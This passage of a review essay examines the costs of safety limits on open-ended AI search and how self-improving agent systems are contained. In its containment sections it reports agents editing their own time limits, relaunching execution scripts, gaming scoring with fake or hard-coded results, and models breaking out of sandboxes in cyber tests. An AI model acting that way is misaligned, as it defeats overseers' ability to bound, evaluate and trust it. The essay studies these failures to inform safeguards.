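where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With Δ = 1, B = 1 and a million steps, U is about 87. In other words, if all million proposals were safe, even the best gate of this kind would accept only 87 of them on average. Scrivens contrasts this with a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Such a gate has no false acceptances, and if it can prove half of the safe changes, it accepts 500,000.

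The size of this gap depends on how alike the two groups look. With Δ = 5, the same formula gives almost 600,000, which is more than the proving gate accepts. But real separations may be far smaller than 1; Scrivens cites measurements between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical systems, from a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). Scrivens also says the result may not hold when changes come from a discrete set, or when designers have already confined the system to a region they know to be safe. The strict impossibility, unlike the ceiling, applies only if the allowed risk falls fast enough from step to step.

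The proving gate has its own cost in novelty. In Scrivens's main example, it starts from a design that someone has already verified, and accepts any change smaller than

r = m/L

where m is the design's safety margin and L is the most that a unit of change can shift its behaviour. For example, if a robot's path stays 2 metres from every obstacle, and each unit of change moves the path by at most half a metre, then every change smaller than 4 units is safe. But all the robots that pass will stay within 2 metres of the original path. The 500,000 accepted changes might be half a million slight variations on one design, and to go further, someone would have to verify a new starting point.

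Novelty and reliable checking are much easier to combine in mathematical proofs. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules, so an unexpected proof can be as easy to check as a routine one. However, the check covers only correctness, and a program that does exactly what its specification requires can still be a working cyberattack.

### Can a ban remove the stepping stones?

Limits on novelty may also block the route to something valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues cite *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book by Stanley and Lehman, for evidence that nobody can easily predict or control where science, technology and art will lead. In AI research, for example, it was unclear for many years that deep neural networks had much potential. If nobody can recognise the stepping stones to valuable discoveries in advance, as Stanley and Lehman argue, a designer who bans an apparently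 useless and slightly dangerous artefact may also lose later discoveries that depend on it.

How much a ban costs depends on its shape. Picture a search on a grid of nine cells that starts in the top left corner, moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right, and has to reach the bottom right. There are six shortest routes, and this table gives the number that pass through each cell:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
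|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6 (start) | 3 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 3 | 6 (finish) |

Forbidding the centre cell removes four of the six shortest routes, so the search can still reach the opposite corner without a detour. Forbidding the whole diagonal from the top right to the bottom left removes all six and blocks every longer route too. When an artefact can vary in more ways, there are more ways around a single forbidden cell. In a 3 by 3 by 3 cube, for instance, 54 of the 90 shortest routes between opposite corners avoid the centre. But a ban that stretches right across the space would still cut the search off.

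Stanley and Lehman argue mainly against setting goals, and a ban is much less restrictive than a goal. A goal-directed search discards most stepping stones, while a search with a ban can keep anything the ban doesn't prohibit. If nobody can tell which artefacts are stepping stones, nobody has reason to think that a small, arbitrary ban will exclude them.

This reply is weaker when the route to a discovery is long and stronger when there are several routes. Suppose a route depends on 50 stepping stones and a ban removes 1% of all artefacts at random. The chance that the route survives is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If ten separate routes of this length lead to the discovery, at least one almost certainly survives. If the ban removes 10% of artefacts instead, the chance that at least one of the ten survives is about 5%.

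Real bans, however, target dangerous artefacts rather than random ones, and the dangerous ones may be those that lead to protection against danger. Research on how a virus enters human cells could help someone design a worse virus or a vaccine, so a broad ban on it might block every route to the vaccine. A narrow ban on finished recipes for viruses would do much less harm to vaccine research. People therefore need to know both how many artefacts a ban removes and whether other routes lead to the same benefits.

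### The impossible triangle

Sheth and colleagues describe the conflict as an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty. Speed is the rate at which a system produces artefacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They write that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off "structural rather than accidental", but they do not derive it from their definition of open-endedness or anything else.

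They also describe the triangle in two ways that are not equivalent. In the diagram, they claim only that no system can have the maximum of all three at once, but in the text they make the stronger claim that any improvement in two has to harm the third. A badly run system could disprove the stronger claim. If it spends half its time producing near-copies of old artefacts, a filter that removes the copies would raise novelty and free reviewers to look for dangers, so the system might become faster, safer and more original.

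Sheth and colleagues use the agent program OpenClaw as their example. Within 60 days of launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and a community registry of over 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that a system can grow faster than its safeguards, but not that it has to, since the same growth with a larger security team might have left fewer vulnerabilities.

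The triangle holds if safety depends on inspecting each artefact, original artefacts take longer to inspect, inspection capacity is fixed, and the system already uses all of it. Suppose reviewers have 80 hours a day, and a familiar artefact takes them one hour but a very original one takes four. They can inspect 80 familiar artefacts a day or 20 original ones. If the system produces 40 original ones a day, half are released unchecked. More reviewers or faster tools would ease all three limits. If a quick test works equally well on familiar and original artefacts, as with proofs, the conflict between novelty and safety may disappear.

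The triangle is more useful as advice. Sheth and colleagues want designers to state their priorities openly, because a team that makes no decision may favour speed and novelty by default. They say the triangle does not mean creativity should wait until safety is fully understood. They suggest that art and games can tolerate freer exploration, while drug discovery may call for slower exploration and more caution about novelty.

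Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, propose a different trilemma and do argue for it from stated assumptions. They claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start. Isolation here does not mean a sandbox. It means that no new information about human values reaches the agents, which train only on their own output. If π* stands for those values and Θₜ for the agents' state in round t, then

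I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

so the agents' information about human values can never increase. The inequality allows it to stay constant, so it does not prove a decline by itself. The rest of the argument concerns sampling. If a safe response makes up one in 10,000 outputs and the agents retrain on 5,000 samples, there is a 61% chance that it is missing from the samples, and then nothing in that round of training maintains it.

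This conflict between safety and creativity comes from the lack of outside correction rather than from novelty. It would be a reason for designers to keep giving a system human feedback, but it wouldn't show that they must choose between the two when a system has that feedback.

### Four places to set a limit

"Limiting novelty" can mean limiting what a search explores, what it keeps, what people release from it, or how fast it runs. These limits differ in how much they reduce creativity and how much they require people to predict.

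A limit on exploration stops the search from creating or testing certain artefacts. Selective discovery aims at this kind of limit, which is the only one of the four that can prevent harm during the test itself. It also depends most on prediction, because someone has to recognise a dangerous artefact before it exists. The argument at the start of this section is therefore strongest here. Designers who cannot recognise dangers precisely have to ban a wide region to cover them, and a wide ban is more likely to block every route to something valuable.

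With a limit on what the search keeps, people or a program inspect each artefact after testing it and decide whether it may enter the archive and have offspring. Because they can examine the artefact instead of predicting it, they can reject fewer harmless ones. But the search cannot branch from anything it has discarded. If it moves one cell at a time on the grid, discarding whatever it finds in the centre blocks the same four routes as never going there. A single inspection may also not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls for one check when an agent adopts an update and another when the agent later uses it, since an update that is safe where it was tested may be unsafe elsewhere. The survey states that this kind of drift does not necessarily put usefulness and safety in conflict.

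A limit on release lets the search use every stepping stone, including dangerous artefacts, as long as only harmless descendants leave the laboratory. For example, a laboratory could let a search produce attacks on its own test network and publish only the repairs. This preserves most of the creativity inside the system, though outsiders cannot build on what the laboratory withholds. Safety depends on containment, because the archive fills up with the artefacts that people most want to keep in. A limit on release also gives no protection against an artefact that can do harm during testing or escape by itself.

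Slowing the search doesn't remove any routes. The 2024 definition depends on the order of artefacts, not the time between them, so a system that produces the same sequence at a tenth of the speed is just as open-ended, although people with a fixed deadline will see fewer of its products. If reviewers can inspect 500 artefacts a day and the search produces 10,000, running it at a twentieth of its speed lets them inspect everything. The extra time helps only if they use it and can recognise a danger. Slowing the search also costs money and delays discoveries, and a developer facing competition may be unwilling to accept either.

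## What do experiments show about the cost of limits?

Most experiments on open-ended search test whether diversity improves performance, and few measure how much a safety rule would hinder the search. But several restrict what a search can explore, keep or change, which gives indirect evidence of this effect.

### Mazes with and without walls

In maze experiments that Lehman and Stanley published in 2011, a neural network steered a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a fixed time. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. A second, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing where earlier robots had not, and a third chose parents at random. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

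| Reward | Easier maze: runs that solved it | Harder maze: runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Progress towards the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| None (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding progress toward the goal took about 56,000. On the harder maze, where some dead ends lead close to the goal, rewarding progress worked no better than choosing at random.

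A goal can therefore greatly limit what a system achieves. POET's comparison with direct training also supports this, since direct training failed on three obstacle courses that POET had created and solved. But POET itself restricted which new courses it accepted and how many were active at once, so the comparison does not show that POET would have done better with fewer restrictions.

A follow-up by Lehman and Stanley suggests that removing restrictions can do harm. They took away two outer walls of the harder maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and the search for progress in 2, a difference that could be due to chance. With the walls in place, a robot has to learn to get past obstacles before it can finish anywhere new, but without them it only has to set off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search depended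 on this limit to exploration because it cut off an endless supply of easy novelty.

In 2010, the same two researchers had built such a limit into the algorithm by adding a minimal criterion to novelty search. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search that rewarded progress. Brant and Stanley later used minimal criteria too, and a single run still produced a broad range of mazes and solutions.

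Safety rules may not bring the same benefit. A minimal criterion of this kind removes candidates that are of little use to the search, but the dangerous candidates that a safety rule removes may be very useful to it.

Lehman and Stanley also limited the search's memory by capping the archive at 250 behaviours, with each new entry overwriting the oldest. All 40 runs still solved the harder maze. They took about 38,000 trials on average, compared with 35,000 before, a difference that could again be due to chance. In another test, they divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Most grids made little difference, but with only 16 squares the search took about three times as long.

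Deleting old archive entries did little harm in these mazes, partly because the archive was used only to measure novelty. New robots descended from the current population, so deleting an entry did not remove a possible parent.

### What is an archive worth when it supplies the parents?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that branches from its archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Clune helped to design, starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The language model itself never changes. The system improves the code around it, such as its tools and working methods, by repeating four steps inside a sandbox:

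- It picks a parent from the archive.
- A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
- The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
- The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Any agent in the archive may become a parent unless its score is already perfect. Its chance of selection is proportional to

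w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

The DGM produced 80 new agents in each experiment. Its best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues compared it with three restricted versions:

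| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive kept only the latest agent that could still edit code, so a bad change held back every later agent. This version gained 3 percentage points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. A version that kept the archive but always branched from the top scorer gained 19.7 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The archive seems to help partly because the system can go back to a good agent, and partly because it can branch from agents that are not the best.

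The family tree of the winning SWE-bench agent supports this, because two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar route in a system that designs optimisation algorithms. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one version scored 0.920, the next 0.877, and a later one 0.971. Rejecting every change that lowered the score would have blocked both routes, though the searches might have found others.

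The DGM's exact figures deserve some caution. The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, so the gap between 38% and 30% is four tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give only one score for each restricted version. The versions also had the same number of attempts but different budgets. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000. These problems matter most for the smaller gaps and are less likely to explain the 27-point gap between the full system and the one without an archive.

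### Why removing an archive is not a safety limit

Removing the archive leaves the search with one possible parent, while a safety rule would remove only some agents, so those 27 points don't measure the effect of a safety rule. In the SWE-bench experiment, about 51% of the new agents could still edit code, and the archive ended up with roughly 40 agents. If a safety rule had banned one in ten of them, the search would still have had about 36 to choose from.

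The DGM already discards the other half of its agents. This probably does very little harm, because an agent that cannot edit code cannot produce offspring. A safety rule might do more harm if it removed the wrong agent. In the SWE-bench run, many later improvements built on agent 24, so banning it might have hurt the results more than banning ten others.

Researchers could directly measure how much a safety rule worsens a search's results by running the same search many times with the rule and many times without. A third set of runs could ban the same number of agents at random, which would separate the effect of losing the specific agents the rule bans from the effect of losing agents in general. None of the DGM's comparisons does this.

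The version in which the starting agent makes every change is closer to a real safeguard. Developers might well want a single program they have examined to write all the modifications, so that no agent can alter the process of improvement. On SWE-bench, that version kept 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement. The loss of 11 points is substantial, but much smaller than the loss from removing the archive.

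All these figures measure how good the best agent became, not how much novelty the search produced. The DGM works towards a fixed benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended process would not have a single objective. Their results show that diversity helps a search reach a goal. If a limit removed many surprising agents but left the best score unchanged, this experiment would not detect the loss.

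### The price of fixing part of the system

Some developers may be happy with a diverse archive but want to prevent the agents from changing certain parts of the program. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what they would lose by doing this. It starts from a weakness of the DGM. The DGM's agents cannot change the step that turns a failed task into a proposed improvement, and people designed that step for programming. The DGM also benefits because an agent that gets better at programming usually gets better at modifying its own code, whereas an agent that got better at writing poetry would not.

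A hyperagent combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. These rewrites can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the order of steps, but not the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times, with 100 iterations per run, on two jobs. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised with rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The median scores on the final tests were:

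| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Starting meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM, designed for programming | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the version without an archive on both jobs. This agrees with the DGM result and is based on more runs. But the zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its language model lacked knowledge about papers. A restricted version that never solved the formatting problem would also have scored zero. The 95% confidence interval for the version without an archive reaches 0.560, so its runs did not all fail.

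The last two rows show that holding a component fixed hurts performance more when the component is poor. The original DGM's fixed step was useless for these jobs. After people rewrote it for each job, the DGM came close to the full hyperagents, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The starting meta agent was also a poor component to hold fixed, because its instructions amounted to one sentence telling it to modify any part of the code.

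In the robot test, however, the hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the adapted DGM often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. Letting a system change its own methods may therefore produce some surprising solutions that a good fixed method misses, even when the scores are close.

Another experiment suggests a possible compromise. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on the first two jobs, stopped them from changing further, and used them to build agents for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The median score rose from 0.0 to 0.630 over 50 iterations. The starting meta agent, also held fixed, scored 0.0. Transferring only the evolved meta agent worked almost as well as transferring the whole hyperagent, while transferring only the task agent helped little.

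In a separate set of runs, the transferred meta agents could keep changing themselves. They reached 0.640 after 200 iterations, hardly more than the fixed ones had reached after 50. This is only weak evidence, because the runs differ in length and were meant to study transfer rather than safety. But it suggests that developers could let a meta agent evolve for a while, examine it and then keep it fixed without losing much performance on the next task. They would then have one program to examine, instead of one that changes at every step.

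### Who chooses the parents and marks the work?

Both systems have an outer loop that chooses parents, tests new agents and stores the results. The *Hyperagents* experiments kept parent selection and evaluation fixed partly for safety, and also to stop agents from gaming the evaluation and to make runs comparable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the system can modify itself.

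Parent selection matters for safety because it decides which agents have descendants. Selective discovery, as Ecoffet and colleagues proposed it, works entirely by choosing parents. A rule against breeding from dangerous agents would belong in the parent-selection code, and agents that could edit that code might weaken or delete the rule.

In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues let the agents edit how the search selects parents. The search began by choosing parents at random, and the newest agent in the archive could then supply a better method. In every run, the agents replaced random choice within the first few iterations with a version of upper confidence bound, a well-known method that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to options the search has tried less often. Later versions were more elaborate, and some explored more when progress slowed.

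The test had five runs for each version. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the median scores were 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 when the agents could edit the rule, and 0.532 with the fixed, human-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. There was no sign that a good fixed rule holds the search back, but a modest drop in performance could easily go undetected in five runs. The agents also started from random choice instead of the human rule, so the test does not show whether they could have improved on that rule. Yu and colleagues used the DGM's approach to parent selection in their own system and also left letting the agents invent a better one to future work.

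These experiments never gave the agents control over evaluation. Researchers would have difficulty measuring how much that limit held the agents back, since an agent that can edit its own scores can raise them without improving. They would need a second evaluation that the agents could not change, which would itself be a fixed limit.

Keeping evaluation fixed may limit improvement more in longer runs. The hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues think the fixed tasks and evaluation may be one reason. They suggest letting the tasks, the evaluators and the search strategy change along with the agents. Developers could begin by letting only the tasks change, because a system can invent new problems for its agents without letting them grade their own answers.

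## Were open-ended systems contained in practice?

The DGM and the hyperagents could not grade themselves, but an agent that can run any command might still delete files, fill a disk or contact other computers. Builders therefore have to contain the system as well as design the search. In an early example from 2024, a system that does research by itself tried to change its own time limits.

### A time limit that the system could edit

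*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes machine learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and turns the results into a paper for less than $15. Clune was one of the senior authors. The system keeps an archive of ideas and uses it to propose new ones, an approach the team took partly from research on open-endedness.

The AI Scientist's coding assistant could freely rewrite the experiment files. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Lu and colleagues also report runaway processes. Sakana AI, the company that announced the system, said the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script.

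The design helps explain why the system would extend its own time limit. When an experiment failed or ran out of time, the system sent the error back to the coding assistant for a fix, up to four times. Extending the time limit removes a timeout error just as well as speeding up the program does. This is ordinary specification gaming, and it does not require an agent that wants to escape.

The announcement probably made the episode sound more serious than it was. In the released code, the program that runs the experiments enforces its own time limit from a separate file. The edit that Sakana AI showed looks like a change to timing code inside the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit. However, the version that produced the episode may have differed from the released one.

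Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote that their system had minimal direct sandboxing, and they advised anyone running it to use a strict sandbox. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their makers, instead describes a controlled sandbox with a two-hour budget. The accounts are hard to reconcile, even though Clune and Cong Lu co-wrote both papers. The 2024 account was written closer to the event.

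A limit is safer where the agent cannot edit it. Several later research agents have firmer limits. *CodeScientist* (2025) allows 90 minutes for each round of debugging and six hours for all rounds together, and it also caps spending. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), the coding agent chooses its own time limit, up to a fixed ceiling. The system in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) has network access while it installs software and downloads data, but by default loses it before the experiment starts.

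### Safeguards for agents that rewrite themselves

The DGM and the hyperagents rewrite their own code, so their builders had more to protect. So did Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, an independent researcher whose system searches for solutions to open research problems and can also propose changes to its own prompts and tools. These are the main safeguards in the three systems:

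| Danger | DGM | Hyperagents | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code damages the host computer | Isolated sandbox | Containers with a restricted workspace | New sandbox for every run |
| An agent contacts outside systems | Limited network access | No general network access | Network off by default |
| A run uses too many resources | Strict time limits | Limits on time, memory and computation | About an hour and $4 per run |
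| An agent tampers with its evaluation | Edits confined to its own code | Fixed evaluation, hidden test tasks | Grading code it cannot edit, hidden scores |
| A harmful change goes unnoticed | Monitoring, traceable archive | Human oversight, released logs | Human review of very large gains, rollback |

Zhang and colleagues also count the DGM's narrow task as a safeguard, because agents could improve only at coding benchmarks. The task limited which changes the search rewarded, but the agents had a tool for running any command, so only the sandbox limited what they could do. The team relied on monitoring to check whether an agent had developed unwanted behaviour, and on the archive, which records the origin of every change. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced roughly six agents a day, few enough for a person to read every change. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful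 or malicious behaviour, and they did not deploy the agents.

The hyperagents had tighter network restrictions, and the team released the prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures for outsiders to audit. The hidden test tasks stopped agents from learning the final test, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still game the training tasks. They also warn that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, and that the safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as the systems become more capable. Hiring more reviewers would help if there were too many changes to read, but not if an agent became skilled enough to find a hole in its container.

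### What happened inside the Infinity Machine

In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest. The Infinity Machine has something like this. Its kernel controls the scoring, archive and budget, and is separate from everything agents may change, such as prompts, tools and memory. The kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its own files. It accepts other edits only if scores on two sets of tasks fall by no more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the previous cost. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the change waits for human review, which makes sense because a sudden jump may come from a flaw in the scoring.

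These controls on self-modification have had very little testing. The system put only one self-written change through the full check. The change raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. All the discoveries in the main campaigns came from the original version of the system.

The scoring had a harder test. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports four cases in which agents gamed it:

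- In a contest to build the smallest neural network that can add ten-digit numbers, an agent rewrote four of the network's parameters as constants in the program, so that they no longer counted. It "reached" one parameter in two and a half minutes, when the true count was five.
- In a search for a quantum error-correcting code, the scoring gave partial credit for near misses, and an unconfirmed code outscored a confirmed one.
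- In a search for planets, which show up as dips in a star's brightness, agents claimed dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light.
- After the researcher tightened the planet scoring, an agent noticed that some kinds of claim still earned unlimited credit and submitted 279 of them.

Isolation did not prevent this gaming, because the agents could exploit the scoring without leaving the sandbox. Of the 39 runs that beat the solution they started from, eight owed some or all of their gain to scoring flaws that the researcher later fixed. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own notes or reports before the researcher found it in the scores, so reading the notes can catch some gaming with little effort.

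Santhanalakshmi Ganesan credits hidden scores and tougher tests of the scoring code, rather than better instructions, with keeping the results honest. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report some evidence for this from coding agents. When they added a written rule against finishing with an empty or untested change, the agent did so more often on unfamiliar projects, in 6 of 20 tasks instead of 3. It never did so with a version that blocked such exits in code. The numbers are small and the second version had other improvements too, but an agent can ignore a written rule more easily than a program that prevents it from stopping.

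Automatic checks can also miss simple mistakes. In three further runs, the Infinity Machine chose its own problems and wrote its own scoring code, and automatic checks replaced human approval. In one run, the code gave worse results higher scores, and no check caught it. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden scores, but did not search the records systematically, so this is weak evidence that none occurred.

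### Is the sandbox really closed?

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, treat sandboxed execution as an ordinary part of the software around an agent, and say that agents that rewrite their own improvement process need strict isolation. They do not count how many systems are contained. The published examples suggest that containment has become normal practice, though teams that take precautions may be more likely to write about them.

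It is harder to check that a sandbox worked as described. Zhang and colleagues released the code for the DGM and the hyperagents. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's public deposits include solutions, notebooks and the programs that verify the results, but the paper does not list the kernel, so outsiders can verify many of the discoveries more easily than the containment. Even complete code shows only how a sandbox should work, not how it was set up for a particular run. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do biological research, all but four of the 540 runs took place in an isolated sandbox.

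In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledged that their models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Raftari, 2026, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*). None of these tests was an open-ended search. OpenAI's agents broke through the intended isolation, while the tests of Anthropic's and Google's models had internet access by mistake.

A sandbox's security therefore depends on its configuration, and many sandboxes need at least one opening. For example, an agent that relies on a language model hosted by another company must connect to it, even if the agent has no general network access. Raftari points out that an agent can bypass a secure container through a service it is allowed to use, and recommends verifying the boundary while the agent is running. This matters especially for open-ended search, which may try many unusual actions over a long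 run and so has more chances to find a forgotten opening.

### Old approvals in the archive

An archive helps people trace where a harmful change came from, but it can also keep unsafe programs in use. Each program enters the archive with a score that reflects the rules at the time. If the rules later become stricter, an unsafe program's old score may still make it look like the best choice.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the DGM's, tested this with the DGM's archive code in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. In one task, a program must check that a user has permission before it acts. A language model reduces the computation the program needs by having it store the answer until the user's access token changes, and the new version passes every test. The service then starts letting users pass their permission on to others, so a user can lose permission when the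 person who granted it loses theirs, even though the user's own token hasn't changed. The new version keeps acting on the stored answer after the permission is gone, while the original program is still safe because it checks every time.

In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing because of the program's old score, even though the archive contained a correct program. All 22 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol as the editing model, but the problem also appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a separate task.

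Re-scoring the archive under the new rules fixed the problem on the original tests, where none of the 48 runs ended with an unsafe program. On separately composed tests, three runs still ended with one, compared with 25 when the search continued for the same number of edits without re-scoring. Re-scoring therefore helps a great deal, but only against dangers that the tests cover.

When Zhang and colleagues used the new tests to re-check only the programs that the language model was about to edit, 22 of 72 runs still ended with an unsafe program in use. When they re-checked only the program in use, none did on the original tests, even though the model sometimes went on editing unsafe programs. An archive can therefore keep an unsafe stepping stone as long as nobody runs it. The DGM could not easily do this, because each parent produces offspring by rewriting its own code, which requires running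 it.

An unsafe program can also survive without any change in the rules. Let A be the set of programs that pass the current tests, out of the program now in use and two new versions of it. A common rule for choosing the next program is

next program = the best program in A, or the current program if A is empty

If all three fail, the system keeps running a program it has just found to be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues examined 14 such cases. Returning to the original program always restored safety, and keeping the current one never did. But the original may also be unsafe after the rules change, so it has to pass the current tests too. If nothing in the archive passes, the system should pause until something does. This gives builders a clear condition for stopping the program in use, which the 2020 paper lacked, but no condition for stopping the search itself.

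The DGM and the hyperagents worked on fixed benchmarks, so their old scores did not go out of date in this way. They would if builders let the tasks and evaluators evolve, as "Hyperagents" proposes for longer runs. Shah and Kathrotia recommend re-testing archived versions whenever safety policies change.

### Did the early papers influence builders?

All three self-modifying systems run in isolation, a precaution the 2019 and 2020 papers hardly discussed. Builders have mostly gone against Clune's 2019 suggestion that the program generating the training tasks could use the internet. When the Infinity Machine runs without human help, the agent that picks the problem and the agent that audits the task can go online to read research papers and lists of open problems, but the search itself has no internet access.

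The DGM and Hyperagents papers cite Clune's essay and the paper by Ecoffet and colleagues when discussing safety in general, but credit neither with a particular safeguard. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan traces the separation between grading code and editable code to engineering practice, and the hidden scores to AIDE², another self-improving research agent.

Citations may understate the influence, because Clune co-wrote the papers on the AI Scientist, the DGM and the hyperagents. The DGM and Hyperagents teams took precautions and discussed the risks openly, as he had urged in 2019, and both said they wanted to draw attention to the safety of self-improving AI. But builders would probably have adopted sandboxes and time limits anyway, since anyone who runs code written by a language model has practical reasons to contain it. A safeguard designed specifically for open-ended search, such as choosing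 parents so that the search avoids forbidden niches, would be better evidence of influence, but none of the papers on the four systems reports one.

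## Was the search steered by human preferences or safety scores?

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that people, or models trained on people's choices, could decide which agents reproduce in an open-ended search. People had already bred pictures and maze-running robots this way, and from 2023 researchers used language models for some of the judging. These systems were meant to make the search more productive, not safer. Since 2025, a few teams have also included safety in the score that guides the search.

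### People as breeders

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the images that looked promising, the program filled the screen with altered copies of them, and other visitors could later continue from the result. One person usually gives up after 10 to 20 generations, but Woolley and Stanley (2014) report in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* that a picture of a skull took 74 generations and one of a car took 106. When they gave the same evolutionary algorithm finished Picbreeder images as targets, it could not reproduce them. They concluded that people are unusually good at spotting stepping stones.

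People also steer a search slowly. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 images from more than 1,000 users in seven years, or about four a day. An automated search can evaluate millions of candidates in a single run.

Woolley and Stanley tried to save human effort by letting people call on novelty search. They used the mazes from the original novelty search experiments and showed each user the paths of 12 robots. The user picked promising robots and then asked for ordinary offspring, for a batch of novel descendants, or for automatic optimisation towards the goal. Six people who knew the field solved each maze five times. On the harder maze, the average number of robots tested per solution was:

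| Method | Robots tested |
|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 7,481 |
| People without novelty search | 24,447 |
| Automatic reward for following the correct route | 26,954 |
| Novelty search alone | 33,320 |

With novelty search, users needed about 32 choices per solution, compared with about 1,180 without it. Seeing the whole maze gave them a large advantage. But rewards along the correct route also guided one automatic search, and it still tested 3.6 times as many robots.

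The experiment did not measure safety, but it showed that people can steer a search away from part of the space by choosing parents, which is what selective discovery requires. In typical runs, far fewer robots ended up in dead ends when people chose the parents than under novelty search alone. Steering was easy here because a robot that entered a dead end did no harm and the dead ends were visible on the screen, whereas deception would be harder to spot.

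### Language models as judges of interest

*OMNI* replaced the human judge with a language model that had learned from general human writing, not from choices made during the search. In its main test, an agent learned tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 dull repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The program sampled tasks more often when the agent's success rate on them was changing. It then multiplied the sampling weights of tasks that the language model marked as boring by 0.001.

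Agents trained this way learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks. They learned nine when the program chose tasks by learning progress alone, and three when it chose them at random. Using the language model worked almost as well as using the researchers' judgement of which tasks were interesting. However, the dull tasks were repeats, combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones, so the result mainly shows that a model can recognise redundant tasks.

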